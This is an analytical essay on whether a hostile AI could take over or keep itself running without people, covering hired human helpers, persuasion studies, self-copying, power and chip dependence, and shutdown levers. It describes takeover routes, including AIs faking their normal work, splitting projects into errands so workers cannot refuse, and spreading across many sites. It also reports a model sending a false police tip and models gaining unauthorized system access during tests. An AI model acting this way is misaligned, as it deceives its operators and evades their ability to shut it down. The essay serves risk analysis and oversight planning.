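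The comparison with another planet overstates AI's independence from humans and understates how much access they give it. People on another planet would have their own power stations, while AI runs in buildings that humans own. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realized what the AIs were doing, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. But people would distrust messages from a hostile planet, whereas they already let AI agents read their email and write their software. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and work together. If many of them sided with people, their total number would be a poor guide to who would win.

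He suggests the AIs could earn money, recruit or threaten people, take over existing machines, and build up a defended site he calls an "AI headquarters".

### Money and hired hands

Distance hardly limits an AI's ability to earn and spend money. Karnofsky points out that a customer can usually rent servers without showing up in person, and he expects AIs to earn a lot by trading on financial markets and developing new technology. But 300 million AIs could not all earn a skilled trader's income, because they would be competing with one another and with the AIs that human traders use. Banks also check customers' identities and can freeze accounts, so an AI would probably need a person or a company to hold its money unless it used cryptocurrency.

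RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical work. An agent or a person posts a task with a place, a price and the proof required. People apply for the task. After the chosen worker sends a photo or other evidence, the website releases the payment. The company says it has more than 787,000 profiles.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two real jobs. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, although a Hungarian artist had actually posted the job to try out the website. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing did not include a reason for the task.

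Others have found the work hard to get. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers made no money in two days of offering his services for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. An AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for a startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

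Two surveys of the website's listings suggest that AI agents post only a minority of them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings collected on February 20 and found that about a third were posted through connections designed for software. The website listed 37 tasks as completed but showed no hired worker for 35 of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks listed on May 31, of which 404 were already cancelled. Only 72, or 9 percent, had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 account names.

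The share of employers that are AIs is uncertain because a person can post through a software connection and an agent can post under a human label. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labeled every listing posted through a software connection as human. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

There is therefore little evidence so far that AI has directed physical work on its own initiative through RentAHuman, but there is good evidence that people would take the jobs. The 303 listings in February had attracted nearly 51,000 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. At that price, $1 million would pay for 40,000 small tasks. YeckehZaare found that about half of the tasks in May required physical action.

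JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) warns that an agent could split one project into hundreds of errands so that no worker would know what the project was for. This would undermine people's leverage over AI. A technician can refuse to repair a machine they know is dangerous, but a courier carrying one sealed parcel wouldn't know of any reason to refuse the job.

Human conspirators already recruit strangers online. In March 2024, arsonists burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies bound for Ukraine. A young British man had organized the fire for Russia's Wagner Group, which he had contacted through the messaging app Telegram. A British court jailed him and several others, but his Wagner contacts remained out of reach. An AI could presumably find similar recruits, and it would need them to stay free only briefly.

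Errands and arson are much easier to arrange than skilled work. RentAHuman's founder says the website concentrates on jobs anyone can do. Running a power station takes trained people who work together for years, which would give them plenty of time to question who was paying them.

### How persuasive is AI?

An AI that couldn't pay people might persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, and all the debaters had time to research the topics and could win cash prizes. The table shows the average shift in opinion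 relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

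AI's lead over human debaters in persuasion seems to come mostly from speed. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

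The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous when offered another bonus.

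In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI hides its attempts to persuade. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

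Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot rarely found a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did encounter the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

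The two studies are compatible. AI is very persuasive when someone has a full conversation with it about the subject, and much less so when it has to slip an argument into its reply to a request for a recipe. An AI trying to change a whole country's opinions in secret would have the same difficulty as the chatbot in the second study.

However, a takeover might require only a few hundred helpers with the right jobs, rather than a change in average opinion. Neither study tested whether AI can persuade anyone to risk a career or prison. Approaching people at random would be dangerous for the AI. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would help a hostile AI and 1 in 1,000 would report it. To find ten helpers, it would have to approach 100,000 people, and about 100 of them would report it. These numbers are invented, and an AI that chose people carefully could do better. Threats are also risky because they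 give the victim a reason to call the police. Paying strangers for errands that look harmless might therefore be safer for an AI than looking for converts.

### Sending a message to the right place

Many organizations send people out in response to a message without asking to meet the sender. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to one of them, the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there.

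The tip had very little effect, and Fortune reports that it was marked as spam. But nobody stopped the model from sending it, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't tell the police until October 7, 81 days later. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives to someone's home.

People have already used false messages to direct physical force from a distance. Between 2022 and 2024, a California teenager named Alan Filion made more than 375 hoax calls and threats, some of which brought armed police to the homes of people who had done nothing wrong. Investigators eventually found him, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. If police forces received thousands of such calls from AI, they would probably start to check them more carefully, which would make hoaxes less useful but would also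 slow the response to real emergencies.

Machines can respond to messages too. Karnofsky expects AIs to find security holes in many computer systems, and thinks people may by then have put AIs in charge of robots and military drones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says each incident involved a single copy of Claude that kept trying to solve its assigned exercise and never tried to coordinate with other agents.

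These incidents are good evidence that current models can break into some systems, but not that they can control much of the physical world, since most computers don't move anything. The ones that open valves or steer vehicles would be far more useful to a hostile AI, but their owners can disconnect many of them from the internet or keep a manual override.

### Everywhere and nowhere

Unlike a body, software can also be copied over a network. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy a one-terabyte model across an ocean in about 13 minutes. Each copy has all the skills of the original, whereas a new human engineer needs more than twenty years to grow up and train. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. An AI might also be able to copy itself to computers it had rented or broken into.

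Running at many sites protects software in the same way that living in many settlements protects people. If people had an independent 99 percent chance of shutting down each site where a model ran, their chance of shutting down every site would be about 90 percent for 10 sites, 37 percent for 100, and 0.004 percent for 1,000. But a cloud company that owned all 1,000 sites might be able to switch them off together.

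Every running copy needs suitable chips, which limits the number of sites. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, enough for ten of the AIs in Karnofsky's calculation. His 300 million copies would need at least 30 million such chips. At a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would use about 30 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United Kingdom. Better chips and more efficient models would reduce these numbers.

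Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" is meant to solve this problem. Human allies would rent property and servers in their own names. The AIs there would earn money, buy more equipment and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Nobody has documented an AI controlling a site like this. Housing even 1 percent of Karnofsky's population would take about 300,000 H100s and 300 megawatts. Companies already build data centers that large, so the building wouldn't look strange, but its owners would have to deal with chip suppliers, the power company, builders and tax inspectors. An AI that depended on one headquarters would also lose much of the advantage of having no fixed location, because anyone who found the site would know where to cut the power. It could use many smaller sites, but it would need more allies, any of whom could expose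 it.

Karnofsky also describes how AIs could act without allies. AIs that already run on a company's servers could fake the results of their normal work while using the machines for their own plans. The company would keep paying for the chips, electricity and repairs as long as it believed the results.

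## When could AI keep itself running without people?

An AI that deceived the company running it would still depend on many people outside that company, such as power plant operators, pipeline crews and the makers of spare parts. One way to gauge that dependence is to ask how long the machines would keep running if everyone vanished overnight.

### The first week

One of the few detailed estimates of how long electricity would last without people comes from a power-plant engineer, who answered a reader's question about a zombie takeover in the Straight Dope column about twenty years ago (Una, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*). At most coal plants, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant, and full bunkers last between 8 and 24 hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expects many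 coal plants to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours if nobody is in the control room. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric dams for days or weeks.

Without people, the grid would fail before its best plants did, because supply has to match demand at all times and each plant that drops out strains the rest. In August 2003, a blackout shut down more than 265 North American power plants within a few hours, even with people working to contain it. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. Nuclear plants could not carry on alone, because they need reliable power from the grid to run and shut down safely, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

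Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote, but it supplies less than a fifth today. Natural gas has replaced much of it, so the first hours might go better now, but the pipelines would still fail within days.

Most data centers have diesel generators for blackouts. Rackspace's *Winter storms operational update* says the company's sites can run on theirs for about 48 hours before somebody has to bring more fuel. A cooling failure leaves much less time. Data centers can tolerate one for minutes, according to the Uptime Institute (2023), which advises data center operators. A modern rack of AI chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and turns about 120 kilowatts of electricity into heat, enough to warm the rack by roughly 10 °C a minute if the cooling stopped and the chips kept working. The chips would switch themselves off before they melted, but somebody would then have to fix the cooling.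 In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading on the CME, a large futures exchange, for more than 10 hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*.

If people vanished today, then, nearly all AI would probably stop within about three days.

An AI that could operate the control rooms would last longer. Una also describes a slower catastrophe, in which the operators have time to prepare. They cut off most customers, split the grid into islands so that one failure can't spread, and ignore unimportant alarms. Coal plants have 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand and could stretch it to six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year before refueling, and dams could run until some essential part wore out. An AI with access to the controls could make many of the same decisions, and it would need to power only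 itself. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 30 gigawatts, slightly more than the average output of all the hydroelectric dams in the United States.

### Spare parts, chips and quartz

After that, the AI would need repairs. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* and reported that data centers built for AI wear out their electrical equipment unusually fast. When a company trains a model, hundreds of thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, and half the load of a gigawatt site can disappear and return every few seconds. Some operators have had to replace the batteries that smooth out these swings after only months or even weeks, and gas turbines have cracked. One person who finances data centers told Malik that some sites run only about 80 percent of the time. Winter weather also disrupted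 the liquid cooling at a Texas site that OpenAI uses and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

These sites have repair crews. Without them, an AI could reduce the strain on its equipment by running at a steady load and not training new models, but pumps and circuit breakers would still fail.

The chips themselves should last for years. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, examine 19,319 GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on, from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They found that 4,220 failed at least once. That is 22 percent in nearly seven years, though the true rate was somewhat higher because some of the chips served for only part of that time. Heat made a large difference, and Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that more than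 90 percent of the best-cooled chips were still working after six years. The Titan data is better evidence than the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most, which Goedecke traces to an anonymous Google employee whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media.

Today's AI clusters may do worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, half the hardware would be out of use within 13 months to three years if nobody repaired anything. That is probably too pessimistic, because software can fix some failures. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for two and a half years and found that many serious errors needed a reset or a reboot. An AI with access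 to the servers could do that itself if it noticed the problem. One memory error at Illinois went on for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

To replace its chips, an AI would need chip factories, which are hard to restart once they stop. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas. The plant took more than a month to return to normal production, even with its whole staff available. The most advanced chips also require printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories to maintain the machines.

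Chip factories use up materials that don't keep well or come from few places. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, typically expires within about a year. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene closed the mines there for about two weeks in 2024, the industry relied on its stockpiles. Metals would be the least urgent problem, because cities and scrapyards hold enough copper and steel to supply a small AI industry for decades without mining.

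The table puts these estimates in order. The last three rows are much rougher than the others.

| Part of the chain | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|
| Chips after a cooling failure | Minutes |
| Most of the North American grid | About a day |
| Diesel generators at a data center | About two days |
| Gas pipelines | One to three days |
| Dams | Days to weeks |
| Batteries and other power equipment at heavily used AI sites | Weeks to years |
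| Stocks of chipmaking materials | Months to a year or two |
| Working AI chips | One year to more than ten |

Without people, an AI could run only until something it needs and can't replace fails or runs out. Even if it could make its own chips, it would shut down within a week if it couldn't refuel the generator that powers it.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone in the world dropping dead at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because it would lose the people who run the power grid and make its chips. Much of what these people know isn't written down, and even rival companies have found it hard to copy.

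AI Impacts argues that even a very clever AI couldn't be sure it could keep itself running without people unless it practiced, and that practicing would expose it, since people are more likely to notice an AI running a chip factory than an AI lying about its goals. It also couldn't easily force or persuade the existing workers to stay on, because it would need so many of them in so many countries. These obstacles might not deter an AI that didn't care whether it survived, but an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to kill people for their resources. AI Impacts admits, however, that humans do sometimes commit murder-suicide.

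The point about practice is the weakest part of this argument. Companies want AI to run factories and power plants, so an AI could practice openly and with their encouragement.

One commenter complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problems from the AI's side, and salvage is an obvious place to start. Suppose a single human-level AI survived on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two robots to control. Solar panels last about 30 years, and houses and data centers would contain hundreds of millions of usable chips. Every chip and panel the robots collected would run another copy. The AI would have plenty of time to rebuild chipmaking, so it could use simpler methods that are too slow for today's industry, such as drawing circuits with an electron beam. This plan avoids the grid, but it needs robots that can climb roofs, rewire panels and repair each other from the first day.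 No robots can do that reliably now, so AI Impacts is right about the present.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would have to take such a gamble. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, another part of the supplement to their book, they guess that it would use human infrastructure until it had built something better. Existing robots could build more efficient robot factories, and existing laboratories could make the DNA for its own biotechnology.

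This reply agrees with most of AI Impacts' argument. In both accounts, an AI that plans well would keep people alive until it could manage without them. The accounts differ on how long that would take and whether anyone would notice. In the meantime, people's survival would depend on their usefulness to the AI, so they would not be independent of it.

An AI could also misjudge how much it needs people, which would be a disaster for both. In RAND's disease scenario, mass death shuts down the AI's infrastructure, but a severe pandemic might do the same just by keeping essential workers at home. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* warns that industries depend on one another so closely that failures could spread from one to the next.

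### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra defined this turning point in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, and the chips, factories, power plants and robots supporting them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Running indefinitely without people would be much harder for AIs than keeping existing systems running for a while. They would first have to maintain their power supply and buildings. They could then run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but only up to a point. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and build new data centers and power plants. Eventually, they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare dangers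 such as solar storms that damage power grids.

Whether AI meets this definition depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. Even a brilliant AI wouldn't meet it if humans still did all the physical work at power plants. Cotra doesn't expect physical automation to lag behind AI's abilities for more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate anything they could. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036.

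She divides the process into three stages in a later post on Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches adequacy in an industry when machines alone could produce something, however badly. It has not reached adequacy in farming, because if every farmer disappeared tomorrow, the tractors would stand still and farm output would fall to zero. AI reaches parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. It has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

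Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could then learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than AI needs now. As companies installed enough robots, AI production, including all the chips and power, would go through the same three stages.

Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in producing AI. At that point, an AI could kill everyone and keep running, but only with great difficulty, because it would have lost its best workers. It would therefore have some practical reason to want people around until it reached supremacy.

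### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks Cotra's timeline is unlikely. In a debate with Cotra published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2026, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never arrive.

Lee reasons mainly from how slowly machines have spread before. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on sidewalks. The robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, though he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits were major reasons. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they will take years to replace most human-driven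 taxis.

**Repair.** Lee thinks poor durability will hold humanoid robots back as much as clumsy hands will. A human body can work for decades with the right inputs, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. Companies will prefer a simple machine bolted to the floor that does 90 percent of a job, with a person to do the rest.

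Cotra suspects that poor software limits today's humanoid robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better software could make many existing robots useful at once, much as it did for self-driving cars.

Lee's argument about repair is stronger for a company than for an AI that doesn't need to make a profit. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 150 hours of work and another robot needs 15 hours to repair it. The fleet would then spend a tenth of its working time on repairs, which might ruin a business but wouldn't stop an AI that had spare parts. The fleet would be unable to maintain itself only if a repair took longer than the time a robot works between breakdowns. But somebody has to build the fleet first, and companies won't build millions of robots that lose money.

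**Unwritten knowledge.** Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know unwritten details, such as which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that future AI may learn new tasks quickly enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

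Lee and Cotra disagreed about how much money there is in this. Lee doubted that replacing workers would make a chip factory run much faster, and thought people had already automated most of the routine tasks. The remaining work is fixing machines when they break, often at night, which takes the kind of knowledge that's hard to write down. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, can't expand fast enough for the AI companies, so anything that helped it open new factories would be very valuable. Lee agreed that new factories would be valuable, but suspected that transferring the knowledge to them would be the hard part.

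Learning to make advanced chips by trial and error would be slow even for an AI that learns quickly, because each wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. An AI could run many tests in parallel and measure wafers partway through, but it couldn't learn everything in a few days. It would learn faster if human experts were still alive to teach it.

Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a robot as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Cotra asked whether he would expect the trend to continue if production of good robots were doubling every year. He said manufacturing costs do fall predictably once production takes off, but nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough for that to start.

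Epoch AI's projections help show how much depends on that starting date. If robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, Epoch thinks factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If production started at 3 million a year and doubled annually, the total number of robots would pass 100 million in about the middle of 2035, just within Cotra's ten years. If useful robots arrived five years later, the total would reach 100 million five years later too, and slower doubling would delay it further. Epoch's figures assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, so AI managers or robot labor might shorten it.

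**Machines that resemble living things.** Lee compares robots with aircraft. Airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Hands that heal may likewise need a completely different technology from steel and plastic, which is one reason he doesn't rule out "never" as an answer.

Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from biology, arguing that a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The AI could then become self-sufficient without hundreds of millions of humanoid robots. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but he expects a new kind of technology to take decades. Neither has much evidence about how long designing such machines would take. If this route worked, people could not predict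 AI self-sufficiency by counting robots.

### How many people does AI need?

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. She guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agreed. She would like to know when that number will fall to a million, then 100,000, then 10,000. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had chosen to help. It would then no longer need the rest of humanity, even though it still couldn't survive alone.

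The workers might not need much training, because the AI could supply the knowledge. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions, watches through cameras on people's heads, and tells them what to do through earpieces. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. It would solve much of the problem of clumsy robots, since people would do the manual work.

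But Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. Cotra suggested that with millions of robots, only thousands of the workers might have to be human. Lee disagreed, because the jobs that need people are scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a cable, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

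Even if robots did 99 percent of the work, AI could still depend on many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its supply chain has 20,000 mines, factories, power stations and repair depots. If each site still needs 10 people to cover every shift, the total is 200,000, not counting anyone who grows their food. To need only 5,000 people, the AI would have to manage with 500 sites.

An AI might be able to keep itself running without people. Today's supply chain is built to serve 8 billion people at low cost, while an AI could make do with fewer products, older chips and salvaged metal. Lee is probably right about an AI that tried to keep the whole modern economy running, but nobody has worked out how much an AI would need just to survive and grow slowly.

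### What has changed since June

Cotra and Lee mostly agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair. He treats humanoids as the main warning sign because he expects specialized robots to leave the last few percent of each job to people. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't amazing, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs for them to use. Cotra would count any kind of automation, and wants somebody to map which tasks people still do at chip factories and power plants.

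Production of humanoid robots has risen quickly. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. A 432 percent rise in a year means doubling about every five months, slightly faster than the six months Epoch AI found for 2022 to 2025. Epoch warned in April that the trend started from a tiny base and that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, though what buyers use them for may be starting to change. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) describes growing use in industry, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that manufacturers have put robots to work on trial factory lines.

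DeepMind's results from July and November show that robots have also become better at handling objects. Cotra had said she would expect a longer wait if there were no progress at all, but there has clearly been some.

Less has been reported about repair. Makers of humanoid robots still publish very little about how often their machines break down. At a Beijing conference in August, a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated how it would inspect a power facility, according to Tao and Zhang. Inspection is useful, but replacing a cracked turbine is much harder.

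Nobody seems to have published a count of the people AI depends on yet, so nobody can say whether the number is falling. It may well be rising, because companies are building new data centers quickly, and Malik's report suggests these need more repairs than their owners planned for.

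## Could people use AI's need for power and chips to stop it?

If everyone stopped working today, nearly all AI would stop within days, so the people who run its power plants and chip factories could try to stop it by withholding their work. To succeed, they would have to notice that an AI is dangerous, agree to act, reach the machines it runs on, and cope with the shutdown's effects on them. Failing at any one of these could ruin the attempt. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the shutdown would have only about a 41 percent chance of working.

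### Noticing and agreeing

People may see an attack but disagree about who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Someone who thought China was attacking would probably want to keep American data centers running to help with the defense, while someone who blamed a rogue AI might want to shut them down. An AI could exploit this disagreement by making its attack look like a government's.

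Many players also thought a rogue AI that had spread as widely as the one in the exercise might be nearly impossible to stop. This is weaker evidence, because the scenario's writers decided how far the AI had spread.

An AI that attacked nobody would be even harder to notice. Karnofsky gives the example of AIs that fake their normal work while pursuing their own plans. From outside, their data center would look ordinary and busy.

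### Finding the machines

AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks 96 of them, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts, more than New York City uses at its peak. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers can tell an AI data center from a warehouse in satellite images by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. When they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits for diesel generators often supply more details. A government could use the same methods and also demand records from the owners.

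People who wanted to shut down AI chips would have only a few major owners to ask. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

But the 96 sites hold only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. If the rest used power equally efficiently, it would need about 18 gigawatts. That would mean some 350 more data centers of 50 megawatts each, many of them unlisted. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are computing, and Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is renting them.

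People might need to shut down only a few of the largest sites to keep a company from training a more powerful model, but nearly all sites to get rid of an AI that had already copied itself. A single 20-megawatt site filled with H100 chips could run about 200,000 of the AIs in Karnofsky's calculation. Closing only the leading developers' sites wouldn't be enough to get rid of such an AI, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other uses.

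Texas has begun to require the switches needed for a shutdown. Utility Dive reports that new sites drawing at least 75 megawatts must have shutoff equipment so that utilities can disconnect them when the grid runs short of power. In July 2026, state regulators ordered one planned data center to be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes, using a physical breaker if necessary. The developer had objected that the site's power plant was smaller than the load, but White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that the plant's size doesn't limit how much demand the state can cut in an emergency.

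Texas wrote these rules to protect the grid, and they don't clearly give anyone the authority to disconnect a site because its AI is dangerous. A disconnected data center could also keep running on diesel for about two days, or on its own gas turbines for as long as gas arrived, so people would have to stop the fuel as well.

### Chips are a slower lever

Advanced chips come from far fewer places than electricity does. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI, finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's *Company Profile* lists six giant factories in Taiwan for the largest wafers, and other factories in places such as Nanjing and Arizona. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

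Other chipmakers are catching up with TSMC in some respects. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, on the market before TSMC did. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, though, and all three companies rely on ASML's chip-printing machines.

Closing the chip factories would stop AI's computing power from growing, but existing AI could keep running because chips can work for years. The world's AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that rate continued, a year without new chips would leave AI with about 30 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and two years with about 9 percent. Closing the factories could give governments more time before a dangerous AI existed, but it would be little help against one already attacking.

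Shutting down chip factories would also be expensive. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, including chips for phones and cars. A government that wanted to stop only AI would have to close particular production lines or control where the finished chips went.

### The cost of switching off

The harm a shutdown would cause depends very much on how precisely people could target it. Disconnecting a few dozen AI data centers would hurt their owners and customers, but homes would keep their electricity, and most of the older software that banks, hospitals and shops use doesn't need AI chips. If people couldn't tell where a dangerous AI was running, they might have to shut down ordinary computers, networks or whole regions of the grid.

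Past failures give some idea of the harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations, even though the power stayed on. The winter storm that stopped Samsung's Texas chip plant in February 2021 also left more than 4.5 million homes in the state without power. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold.

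Even a precise shutdown could destabilize the grid if everyone did it at once. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that grid experts fear the sudden disconnection of data centers could set off a cascade that takes other sites and power plants offline. To avoid blackouts, operators would have to reduce the load in a planned order, which would take time and warn the AI.

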